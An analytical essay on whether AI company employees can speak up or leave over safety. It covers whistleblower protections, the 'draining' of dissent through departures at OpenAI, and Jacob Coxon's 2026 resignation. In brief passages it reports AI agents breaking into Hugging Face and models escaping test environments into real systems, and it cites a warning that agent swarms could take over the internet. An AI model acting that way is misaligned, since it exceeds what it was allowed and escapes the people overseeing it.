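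A court can also order a company to stop retaliating while a case is under way, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The federal bill has no such provision. Under the bill, an employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court if the Secretary had not decided after 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and damages, including her legal costs.

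How much double pay helps an AI employee depends on whether it covers equity, which makes up much of their pay. Gitau and colleagues cite figures that put the median engineer's pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court didn't count the equity as pay, double pay for a year out of work would come to about $557,000, the same amount the engineer would have earned anyway. Courts haven't settled whether unvested equity counts, and one recently held that stock options are not wages. The bill could remove the doubt by mentioning equity.

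Even incomplete legal protection can change an employee's decision. In the invented payoff example, one employee stayed silent, which was worth −4 to her, because she had a lot of equity and arguing inside the company would have been worth −5. Punishment by her managers lowered the value of arguing by 3. If she expected the law to offset half of that loss, arguing would be worth −3.5 and she would speak.

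Fines for retaliation are too small to worry a large company. California can impose up to $10,000, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue above which a developer counts as large. The same company could be fined $1 million for failing to follow its safety framework. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, so the maximum for such a company would be at least $5 million. They also want criminal penalties for managers who deliberately retaliate.

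No AI employee is publicly known to have sued under SB 53, and California has published no figures on how many have used the law. The Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports every year from January 2027, but it will not show how many people the law has encouraged to speak to their managers.

### How broad should protection be?

Past experience supports defining whistleblowers broadly. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to protect people who report fraud at listed companies. According to Gitau and colleagues, the lawmakers who wrote the act complained that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress then changed the law. AI legislation could repeat this mistake if it leaves out people who see the danger but whose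 employer or job title it doesn't cover.

Outside testers are the clearest example. A researcher at an independent organisation may discover that a developer has hidden an alarming result. Because she isn't the developer's employee or contractor, even the federal bill might not protect her if the developer retaliated by ending her access to its models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended legal protection for outside evaluators as well as whistleblowers.

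Many foreign staff work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so an engineer who loses her job may also have to leave the country. Winning a lawsuit two years later wouldn't help her much. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay and work while her complaint is pending.

Supporters of broad protection also say that it places little burden on companies, and LawAI adds that it is easy to enforce. Such laws don't require a company to run a particular test or delay a release, which may explain why the federal bill has supporters in both parties.

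The case for narrower protection is partly that it would improve the quality of reports. When a danger breaks no law, only employees who work on such dangers have the right to report it under SB 53, and LawAI accepts that they are likely to be well informed. A salesperson who misunderstood a test result could waste investigators' time. But the law could deal with this by requiring reasonable grounds for a report, which the salesperson would probably lack, without excluding an engineer who has them.

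Employers may also worry that someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work will file a safety report to protect herself. Requiring the company to produce clear and convincing evidence makes this more tempting. A company that keeps honest records of her performance should be able to meet that standard, but a small one may keep a bad employee rather than pay for a lawsuit.

The law has a harder time with employees who think their company's whole business endangers the public. If it protected every expression of that belief, managers could hardly discipline these employees for continuing a dispute they had lost. The word "specific" in these laws helps limit what is protected. A researcher who reports that a named model went on sale without a virus test has described a specific danger, while one who says that nobody should build superintelligence probably hasn't. Yet some people resign over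 their worry about superintelligence, and whistleblower law offers them very little protection.

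## Does easy exit drain dissent from a company?

When a worried employee resigns, her colleagues lose an ally who could criticise the company from inside. Hirschman thought this loss could be serious, because the first people to leave a declining organisation are often those who would have fought hardest to improve it. Draining is the loss of internal dissent when the most concerned members leave first. If it happens at AI developers, each resignation over safety could weaken the next objection, and employees might object less even as their company became more dangerous.

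### Why the most concerned may leave first

In chapter 4 of his 1970 book, Hirschman argued that the customers who valued a product most may be the first to leave when its quality falls, whereas a price rise first drives away those who barely thought it worth buying.

In an invented example, a wine costs $20 a bottle. A casual drinker thinks it is worth $21, and a connoisseur thinks it is worth $40. If the price rises to $22, the casual drinker stops buying it and the connoisseur continues. If the price stays at $20 but the wine gets worse, the casual drinker hardly notices and still thinks it is worth $20.50, so he keeps buying it. The connoisseur now thinks it is worth only $25. She can buy a better wine for $30 that she values at $42, which leaves her $12 better off instead of $5, so she switches and the winery loses the customer best able to explain what went wrong.

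The customer leaves only because a better wine is on sale. Hirschman made the same point about schools. Parents who care a lot about teaching may leave a bad state school for a private one. But if the best private school deteriorates, they have nowhere better to go and are more likely to stay and complain.

Concerned employees are therefore likely to move from careless AI developers to more careful ones. A concerned researcher already at the most careful company has to argue or leave the industry. This may help explain why senior staff at Anthropic publicly supported Jacob Coxon's warning when he resigned, though a company with a reputation for caution also attracts more worried people.

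Hirschman assumed that the people who care most are also the best at complaining. At an AI developer, however, the most frightened employee may be a junior researcher whom managers ignore, while a mildly worried head of engineering can delay a release with one email. If the junior researcher left, the average level of concern would fall, but the company's chance of changing course would not fall much.

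### The lazy monopoly

In chapter 5 of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman described the lazy monopoly. Unlike the exploitative monopoly people usually fear, it has managers who want a quiet life more than money. A little competition suits them because it removes the customers who would otherwise make trouble. The Nigerian railway, for example, lost its angriest shippers to trucks.

Such managers may even help their critics leave. Hirschman's example was Latin American governments, which readily let political opponents go into exile. He called this almost a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". A Colombian law paid former presidents as many US dollars if they lived abroad as they would have received in pesos at home. A dollar was then worth five to ten pesos, so former presidents had a strong incentive to leave the country.

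The leading AI developers compete hard for customers and pay enormous sums to keep good researchers. But a company can be energetic about its products and lazy about safety, and its managers may be relieved when a persistent critic finds another job. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a company gives way only if it values keeping the employee enough. If she often holds up releases, managers may think they would be better off without her, and her threat to resign will not worry them.

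Paying people to leave quietly, as Anthropic did with some severance agreements until 2024, can have much the same effect as Colombia's pension law. But companies also pay severance to people who have never criticised anything, and nobody has shown that an AI developer deliberately used severance to get rid of its safety critics.

### Are AI developers close substitutes?

Loyalty slows the loss of dissent because it keeps concerned members in place long enough to complain. In chapter 7, Hirschman argued that loyalty does the most good where it seems least reasonable, in an organisation that closely resembles others a member could easily join. Most people need no special loyalty to stay in their own country, since emigrating is hard. But if a town has two similar chess clubs, members may switch at the first annoyance, and neither committee will hear a complaint unless some members are unreasonably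 attached to their club.

For many engineers, the leading AI developers are close substitutes. Several have offices in San Francisco, the work is similar, and California enforces almost no bans on joining a competitor. An engineer who leaves loses her unvested equity, but a rival that wants her badly enough can offer a new grant to replace it. Safety staff have moved in both directions between OpenAI and Anthropic. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic for OpenAI.

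The companies may look less alike to someone who is worried about catastrophe. If she believes one developer is much more careful than the others, she has a good reason to move there, and only very strong loyalty to her present employer would stop her. If she thinks they are all reckless, moving between them achieves little, so she might stay where she has friends and some influence, or leave the industry.

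Moves between developers don't reduce the number of worried people in the industry, but they can leave them unevenly spread, with perhaps hundreds at one company and hardly any at another. Buck Shlegeris's argument for keeping ten concerned people at a careless company suggests that this would be a bad outcome, because the hundredth such person at a careful company probably adds much less than the first at a careless one.

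### How one departure can lead to another

An invented example shows how the departure of worried employees can lead to more departures. Five people work on a team, and each has a score from 0 to 10 for how worried they are about the company's AI. Anyone whose score is 3 or more above the team's average finds the job unbearable and leaves, perhaps because she loses every argument or is tired of colleagues treating her as a crank.

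| Stage | Levels of concern | Average | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 5 | The person at 9 |
| After one departure | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 4 | The person at 7 |
| After two departures | 5, 3, 1 | 3 | Nobody |
| After hiring two people at 7 | 7, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 4.6 | Nobody |

The person at 7 would have stayed if the person at 9 had. Her opinion did not change, but that departure left her the most worried member of a less worried team. A manager who persuaded the person at 9 to stay would therefore have kept both critics.

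Loyalty can stop the process. If people left only when they were 4 or more above the average, the person at 9 would still go, but the person at 7 would stay. If they left only when the gap was more than 4, nobody would leave.

How a company hires also matters. Two new people at level 7 are comfortable together, but one alone would raise the average only to 4 and would soon leave. If the company hired them a year apart, the first might be gone before the second arrived. Hiring less worried people can also drain dissent. If five engineers at level 2 join the team in the last row, the average falls from 4.6 to 3.3 and both people at level 7 leave, although nobody has become less worried and the company has not dismissed anyone.

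The example assumes that people leave when they feel out of place, but some stay for that very reason. An employee who thinks the danger reaches everyone may decide that a team with an average concern of 3 needs her more than a team with an average of 7. Levels of concern can also change. If a frightening incident had raised the three remaining people from 5, 3 and 1 to 7, 5 and 3, the team's average would have returned to its original 5, though with two fewer members.

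Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, offered a related explanation of why some cults seem to become more fanatical after a prophecy fails in a 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Similarly, Yudkowsky suggested, a failed prophecy drives out the more sceptical members, who had been restraining the others. The group can then become more extreme even if no individual does. Undecided members may also change their minds, because they now hear only one side.

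His evidence consists of anecdotes, such as a mailing list that moved to the left after a few members insulted its libertarians until most of them quit. Still, he adds to Hirschman's account, which is mainly about lost complaints, the idea that departures can change the views of those who stay. At an AI developer, employees who were unsure about a risky release might come to think it normal once the colleagues who objected have gone.

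Yudkowsky also thought that groups should be slow to expel an articulate troublemaker, because a person who disagrees with everything makes milder critics look reasonable. This view is more generous to dissenters like George Ball than James Thomson's was. Even if the Johnson administration tamed Ball, his presence may have made it easier for a less senior official to express a small doubt.

### How many safety staff left OpenAI?

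The best-known estimate comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who said that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, August 2024). If both figures are right, about 14 people, or roughly 47%, had left.

Kokotajlo knew many of these people, and some of his friends still worked on AGI safety at OpenAI. But this was one former employee's count, with round numbers and no published list. Goldman named ten people who had left that year, including Leike, Ilya Sutskever and another co-founder, John Schulman. It isn't clear whether Kokotajlo's count included Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed. With only 30 people in the group, removing two of the 14 from the count of departures would lower the share to 40%.

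OpenAI did not offer a different number. It told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and that it agreed rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

Kokotajlo's description of how people left fits the draining theory well. He said they had not coordinated but were "sort of individually giving up". He described a chilling effect on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what they could publish. He also said that the majority's opinion shapes which views count as reasonable at a company, much as the average does in the invented example. But he couldn't say why each person had left, and he was a critic who regretted not leaving sooner.

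The 47% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many other researchers left. If 30% of OpenAI's comparable staff resigned over the same months, about nine of the 30 would probably have left anyway, and only about five of the departures would need a special explanation.

#### What hiring has done since

OpenAI now has far more people working on safety than the 16 Kokotajlo counted, at least by its own definition. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined its board in August 2024, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the number was about 200. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), he counted people who build guardrails, test models for dangerous abilities, train them to follow human values, write the rules for their behaviour and carry out investigations.

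Kokotajlo's figure of 16 covers people who worked on the dangers of future AGI, while Kolter's 200 also includes people who work on the safety of current products, so the two figures don't show an increase. Someone who stops a chatbot from using abusive language may have no fear of catastrophe, and an engineer who trains new models may be terrified of one but appear in neither count.

The size of the company matters as well. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 staff in July, according to an organisation chart for The Information (Palazzolo, 2026), so 200 people would be about 4.4% of them. In March it was planning to grow to about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that Tetley (2026) summarised. At that size, it would need about 356 safety staff to keep the same share. If the number of safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall to 2.5%, and those remaining could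 be in the position of the two people at 7 after the five engineers arrived.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, argued that the people responsible for making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, counts roughly 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. That leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, which seems low for two companies with large safety research programmes. According to the summary, the count does not define a safety role. Different definitions could easily explain the result.

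### Did people leave, or did OpenAI break up their teams?

A team can disappear because its members resign or because managers reorganise the company. Hirschman's theory is about resignations, so a safety team's closure alone is weak evidence that easy exit drains dissent.

The effects of resignations and management decisions can overlap, as they did on OpenAI's superalignment team. The resignations came before the company dissolved the team, as the draining theory would predict, but Leike's complaint was partly about a shortage of computing power, which managers controlled. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some who remained had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

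Rosie Campbell's departure happened in the opposite order, with OpenAI closing her team before she left. She belonged to its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI, including the danger of a few companies gaining too much power. Campbell testified in the same lawsuit as Kolter that she learned in late 2024 that the company would dissolve the team. Its members could apply for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left, according to Piedmont Exedra. In a list of departures, she would look like someone who had given up on the company.

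In February 2026 news broke that OpenAI had disbanded another group, the mission alignment team, which it had set up in September 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved all seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. OpenAI called this routine reorganisation, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). Nobody left the company then, though Achiam had gone by August.

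The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause a catastrophe, but OpenAI denied it. Engadget corrected its story and apologised for the earlier version in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which said the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The newspaper and OpenAI agreed that different senior people now handled biological, cyber and other risks. OpenAI said they all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

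The dispute may be partly about what counts as a team. Nobody seems to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that can improve itself. The episode should not count as an exodus, and the available evidence does not confirm a closure either. Some safety leaders left OpenAI around the same time, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor. But other parts of the company were losing people too. TNW cited a count of twelve executives who had left that year, many of them from the business side.

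OpenAI had already changed the leadership of its Preparedness team in July 2024, when it moved the team's founder, Aleksander Mądry, to another research job, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. A list of people who no longer held safety jobs would include him, but he had not resigned from the company.

Breaking up a team can still weaken dissent. Suppose three people with a concern level of 7 work together, so none of them feels out of place. The company then moves each one to a different team of four people at level 3. Each newcomer is now 3.2 above the new team's average of 3.8, and all three leave. A manager might make such a change to silence critics or to put safety experts closer to the engineers. TNW gave the second reason as a serious argument for OpenAI's new arrangement, since a central safety team can accumulate warnings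 that nobody acts on.

#### Perhaps the concern spread

It is also possible that the people who stayed at OpenAI became more worried. If the departures of 2024 drained the company of dissent, dissent had evidently returned by the autumn of 2026, when David Robinson resigned and the three dismissed safety researchers published their letter.

New recruits may have brought this dissent with them, or existing staff may have changed their minds as AI became more capable. An employee who had thought fears about AI were exaggerated might reasonably have reconsidered after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In July 2026 staff at several AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development, which also suggests that many more employees were worried than the few who resigned. But a public letter is easier to see than a private objection, so dissent inside OpenAI may still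 have weakened while public criticism of the industry grew.

### Do people complain less when leaving is easy?

Researchers have studied this question more carefully in customers than in employees. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) studied complaints about US airlines. They collected every tweet that mentioned one of the seven largest carriers between August 2012 and July 2014 and matched many of them to the customer's home city. The published version (Gans et al., 2021) reports a total of 4 million tweets.

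An airline with little competition might get more complaints because its customers are stuck with it or because its service is worse. To separate these explanations, the economists looked at daily changes in punctuality within each city. When an airline's flights ran late, people there tweeted about the airline more. The increase was larger where the airline operated a large share of the flights and passengers had fewer alternatives.

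This fits the idea that easy exit reduces voice, but Gans and colleagues gave a different reason for it from Hirschman's. In their model, a passenger complains only if she expects compensation worth more than the trouble of complaining. The airline pays only if her future business is worth more than the compensation. Where it has little competition, it makes more money from each passenger and so has more reason to keep her happy. If complaining costs her $10 worth of effort and her future business is worth $30 to the airline, a payment of $20 would suit them both. If competition cuts the value of her business to $5, the airline won't offer enough to make complaining worthwhile. (These figures are invented too.)

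The airlines' replies partly support this explanation. Airlines answered just over 20% of the tweets in a sample, and were more likely to answer customers from cities they dominated and those who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme. Customers who got a reply were more likely to tweet again. For an AI developer, this suggests that the number of objections may depend as much on whether managers respond as on how easily staff can leave.

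In slides on the study, *Exits, Tweets and Loyalty* (2016), a discussant asked whether complaining makes airlines improve and whether it substitutes for leaving. The discussant also suggested that some of the tweets might be ordinary customer service requests that people would once have made by phone. The study measured when people complain and did not show that their complaints made flights more punctual.

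An earlier study by Beard, Macher and Mayo (2015) found a similar result in complaints about telephone companies to the US communications regulator. According to Gans and colleagues, the regulator received fewer complaints from more competitive markets, even after the researchers accounted for customers' ratings of service quality.

Neither study tested whether the people most inclined to complain left first. An airline could receive fewer complaints in a competitive city because its angriest passengers had switched, which would mean that easy exit had drained dissent. But it could also receive fewer because passengers who could switch didn't bother to complain, or because the airline ignored them.

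There is also good evidence that exit can increase voice. The economists Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz studied Swedish emigration to the United States in the nineteenth century. Severe frosts drove many people to leave, especially where it was easy to reach a port, so the researchers could compare areas that lost more people with areas that lost fewer, for reasons unrelated to politics. In areas with more emigration, more people later joined the labour movement and went on strike. Those who stayed could threaten to leave too, which may have given them more power over employers. Emigration and protest grew together more dramatically in East Germany in 1989.

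In some ways, AI employees are more like the Swedes than like airline passengers. They bargain with an employer, work beside each other and know people who have left. But a Swedish farm worker wanted better conditions for himself, and his employer suffered if he emigrated. A safety researcher may want her company to give up a profitable product, and managers may be glad to see her go.

### Can having no way out strengthen dissent?

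In 2022 the political scientist Leonard Schoppa argued that making exit easier does not always make organisations more responsive. He was replying partly to Clark, Golder and Golder, who had concluded that voice is powerful only when people can leave. Schoppa agreed that members have power when leaving is very easy, but he thought they could also gain power when leaving is nearly impossible, because they then have a strong reason to organise.

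He gave two reasons for this. First, a sudden shock that people can't avoid individually can push many of them to act together. For example, a dictator who multiplies the price of water by five may face an uprising because nobody can do without water. Second, people who stay in one place get to know and trust each other, which makes it easier to organise, and these ties never form if neighbours or colleagues keep moving away.

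Schoppa thought the worst case was when leaving is moderately difficult. Most people then find it too hard to leave casually, but the most determined can still go instead of organising, so there is neither a wave of departures nor a united protest. He drew this as a curve with a dip, based on reasoning rather than measurements, and called for experiments to test it.

For many AI employees, leaving may be neither very easy nor very hard. They would lose a lot of unvested equity by resigning, but the most sought-after researchers can find another job within weeks. Tenures are often short, so colleagues have little time to build the trust needed to sign a risky letter together. Suppose eight members of a ten-person team are worried, and managers will listen only if at least six sign. If three of the eight leave, the remaining five are too few to make managers listen.

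Schoppa's argument suggests that a public evil such as AI risk could lead worried people to organise across several companies and outside them, because they can't escape the danger by resigning. Changing jobs would then weaken the movement less, since someone who moved from OpenAI to Google DeepMind could keep signing the same letters. But her old company would still have one fewer person to argue with managers before a release.

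### What data would decide the matter?

A company could test whether departures are draining dissent by confidentially surveying its staff every six months about how worried they were about AI risk and whether they had objected to anything. An outside organisation would have to hold the answers, because few people would be candid with their managers. After two or three years, that organisation could check whether the most worried people had left more often than others in similar jobs. It would also need to know whether each person had resigned, been dismissed or lost their team in a reorganisation.

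If dissent were draining away mainly because people quit, the most worried employees would leave at a higher rate even when their teams stayed intact, and their remaining colleagues would object less often afterwards. If reorganisations were the cause, departures would cluster in the months after managers broke up a team. If concern were spreading, the same people would report more worry in later surveys. The average level of worry across the company could not separate these explanations, because hiring 1,000 unworried salespeople would lower it even if no safety researcher left or changed their mind.

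Researchers could also study the timing of objections around a tender offer, which makes leaving easier for everyone who has been waiting to sell, whatever they think about safety. They could compare teams whose members held a lot of saleable equity with teams whose members held little, and see whether written objections per person fell more in the first group after the sale. The count has to be per person because a smaller team will normally write fewer objections.

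AI developers hold some of this information in personnel files, internal messages and reports to their safety channels, but they don't publish it. Outsiders could still improve on Kokotajlo's estimate by listing everyone named on a company's safety papers in a given year, checking public profiles to see where those people worked two years later, and doing the same for people named on its other research. This would show whether safety researchers leave faster than their colleagues, but it would miss people who never publish and wouldn't show why anyone left.

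## Can a loud departure strengthen the dissent of those who stay?

In 1970 Hirschman treated exit mainly as a threat to voice, because people who leave can no longer complain from inside. He revised this view after the events of 1989, when East Germans left for the West in huge numbers and many of those who stayed protested and helped bring down the government. Gehlbach recounts that in a 1993 essay Hirschman asked how exit and voice had come to work "hand in glove" after undermining each other for forty years.

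If the same thing can happen at an AI developer, a researcher's public resignation may prompt more dissent among the remaining staff than the company loses when she leaves. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the best test so far, because several people who still worked there publicly agreed with him.

### East Germany in 1989

For decades East Germany fitted Hirschman's original theory well. East Germans who reached West Germany automatically became citizens and kept their language and culture, so leaving was more attractive to them than to Poles or Hungarians. Even after the Berlin Wall went up, at least 10,000 people a year moved west. Protest was dangerous, as the violent suppression of a 1953 uprising had shown, and dissidents had no ally like Poland's Catholic Church. The government also encouraged some of its loudest critics to emigrate.

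In 1989, Hungary opened its border with the West, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. The demonstrations grew, although the departures should have weakened the opposition. The Wall fell in November, and on 7 December the government met with opposition groups and soon agreed to free elections.

Gehlbach applied his bargaining model to the puzzle. In the model, people organise only if the cost of organising, *w*, is less than (1 − *a* − *b*)/2, where *a* is what the people get if they leave and *b* is what their leaders get. As an invented example, suppose that before 1989 *a* was 0.3, *b* was 0.4 and *w* was 0.3. The limit was 0.15, so nobody organised. An open border that raised *a* to 0.4 would have lowered the limit to 0.1 and made protest even less likely.

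Something else must have changed too. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had spoken in favour of reform and not intervened in Poland or Hungary, so protest seemed less risky. The exodus also began to hurt the East German leaders, one of whom called it "tormenting". If *w* fell to 0.2 and *b* to 0.1, the limit would rise to 0.25 and people would organise even though leaving had become easier.

Hirschman also thought people could see from the exodus that the state was weaker than it had seemed, since it could no longer keep its citizens in. Other scholars added that East Germans had not known how unhappy their neighbours were, because few people dared to discuss it, and the departures gave them a good idea. As more people left, those who felt loyal to the country became more determined to change it. Some demonstrators in Leipzig chanted "We want out", but others chanted "We're staying here",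 which probably worried the government more.

In 2003, the sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared emigration and protest across East German counties and municipalities. According to Gehlbach, they found that places that lost more people had more protest when emigration was low, but less when it was high. One explanation is that the first departures encourage those who remain, while later ones take away the friends and workmates who would have marched with them.

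A comparison between places can't prove that emigration affected protest, because something else, such as a hated local party boss, might have increased both. But such a cause would not easily explain why protest declined where emigration was highest.

The result seems to contradict Leonard Schoppa, who expected organisations to be least responsive when leaving is moderately difficult. But Pfaff and Kim measured how much people protested, while Schoppa was interested in whether they got what they wanted. A moderate number of departures could produce a lot of protest but very little reform.

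### How people reveal a hidden view

A preference cascade happens when people who have been hiding an opinion reveal it one after another, each encouraged by those who went before. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. If everyone pretends to support the government, each person may think she is nearly alone in hating it. A small event can then set off a large change without anyone changing her mind.

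Suppose seven people at an AI developer all think it is being reckless, but none has said so publicly. Six of them would speak up after hearing from enough others. Two of the six need to hear from one person, and the other four need to hear from two, three, four and five people respectively. When the seventh person resigns, nobody has spoken yet, because the other six are all waiting to hear from someone else.

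| What happens | People who speak out | Of these, still at the company |
|---|---|---|
| The seventh leaves quietly | 0 | 0 |
| The seventh leaves loudly | 7 | 6 |
| The two boldest have already left and signed away their right to criticise; the seventh leaves loudly | 1 | 0 |
| The two boldest and the seventh all leave loudly | 7 | 4 |

In the second row, the resignation prompts the two boldest colleagues to speak. With three people speaking, the next two join them, and then the last two. In the third row, the same resignation prompts nobody to speak because the people who would have responded have left. The last row has as many critics as the second, but fewer of them can still argue with managers or refuse to work on a release.

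Giving reasons for leaving matters more at an AI developer than it did in East Germany, where neighbours could guess why a family had abandoned its flat and crossed into Austria. When an engineer leaves OpenAI for Google DeepMind, her colleagues may reasonably suppose that she got a better offer unless she tells them otherwise.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text and other data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself.

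He criticised the two companies for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were trying to get there first because they thought no rival would be as responsible, Nolan reported. He also wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people admitted their fear in private but used calmer language with the press.

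As Stanciuc explained, Coxon's complaint was that neither company's safety work could withstand the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He did not say that the work was fake. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

In an interview the next day, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing on. His resignation was therefore a warning about where the industry was heading, and he did not allege that Anthropic had skipped a test or broken a rule.

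He left Anthropic after about four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, so in principle he could profit if Anthropic lost ground to it. But he had criticized OpenAI at least as harshly, and a successful campaign to slow the whole industry would probably make his remaining shares worth less.

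Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately replied to the Associated Press, according to its report on MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, reports that Anthropic later told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and that OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets.

### What his colleagues agreed with

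Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, answered within an hour and a half. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve superintelligence alignment. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. He said researchers had no reliable way of aligning AI systems, only methods that could nudge them towards better behaviour. He stressed that he was speaking for himself.

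Others followed over the next day, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among colleagues. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right about what many researchers believed.

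These people did not all endorse everything Coxon had written. Hubinger was responding to the post about what AI developers believe, and he added that Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that the company was acting irresponsibly. Wang responded to the post containing that charge, but wrote mainly about the lack of a scientific plan. An employee can agree that AI may kill everyone and still think her own company is the best one to build it, which is what Coxon had said people at Anthropic thought.

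The most senior agreement came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who published a 3,800-word essay on 12 September calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk then agreed on the need for a slower pace (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*), all within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

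On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Paddo compared their proposals and found that the two agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. Amodei wanted independent auditors and a slower pace, but wrote that this did not mean halting training or technical progress.

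His agreement could have made it much safer for an Anthropic employee to call for a slowdown the following Monday, since she would be agreeing with her chief executive instead of contradicting him. Gorbachev's support for reform similarly made protest seem safer in East Germany. But a colleague who wanted a ban might now find it harder to get a hearing, because the company could say that it already shared her concerns. George Ball's colleagues likewise welcomed his doubts about Vietnam without acting on them.

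### Did the resignation cause the agreement?

Coxon's colleagues were already worried. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed the July letter on slowing automated AI development without having to resign. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had also announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards.

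These events could explain both the resignation and the response. Coxon told Axios that the incidents had made the danger evident, Marks cited them in his reply, and Amodei's essay opened with fears about self-improving AI and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, voiced at least some of his concern publicly on the Sunday before Coxon resigned (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*), although he is sometimes counted among the people Coxon inspired.

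The resignation does seem to have determined when the others spoke and how bluntly. Hubinger, Wang and Turner all attached their comments to Coxon's posts, and it is unlikely that each independently chose those two days to discuss human extinction. The July letter had asked for something fairly technical, but after Coxon's posts, people were giving personal estimates of the chance that everyone would die.

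It is less clear that the resignation influenced Amodei. He wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and told CBS News (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026) that the speed of progress was a warning sign. He could have written the 3,800-word essay in four days or had a draft ready for weeks. The resignation may have hastened the essay or changed its tone, but confirming this would require the drafts or accounts from people who saw them.

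The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, and paddo agreed. The term fits what the public saw better than what happened inside the companies. Wang described the fear as common among colleagues, so those colleagues presumably knew about it already. It was hardly a secret outside the companies either. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Coxon's colleagues gave the public names and job titles to attach to those numbers. That matters to legislators and investors, but it isn't the same as employees discovering that their colleagues agree with them.

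### Why earlier departures had less effect

Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, was much more senior than Coxon and made a more specific complaint about his employer. Yet Coxon's post had 169 million views by 13 September, roughly 28 times as many as Leike's. Paddo attributes the difference mainly to colleagues who confirmed what Coxon had written, and says that people inside had mostly kept quiet after earlier resignations.

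This is plausible, but the audience probably also helped produce the replies. A senior researcher is more likely to comment on a post that everyone is discussing, and her comment then brings the post more readers. Total view counts cannot show how large each effect was.

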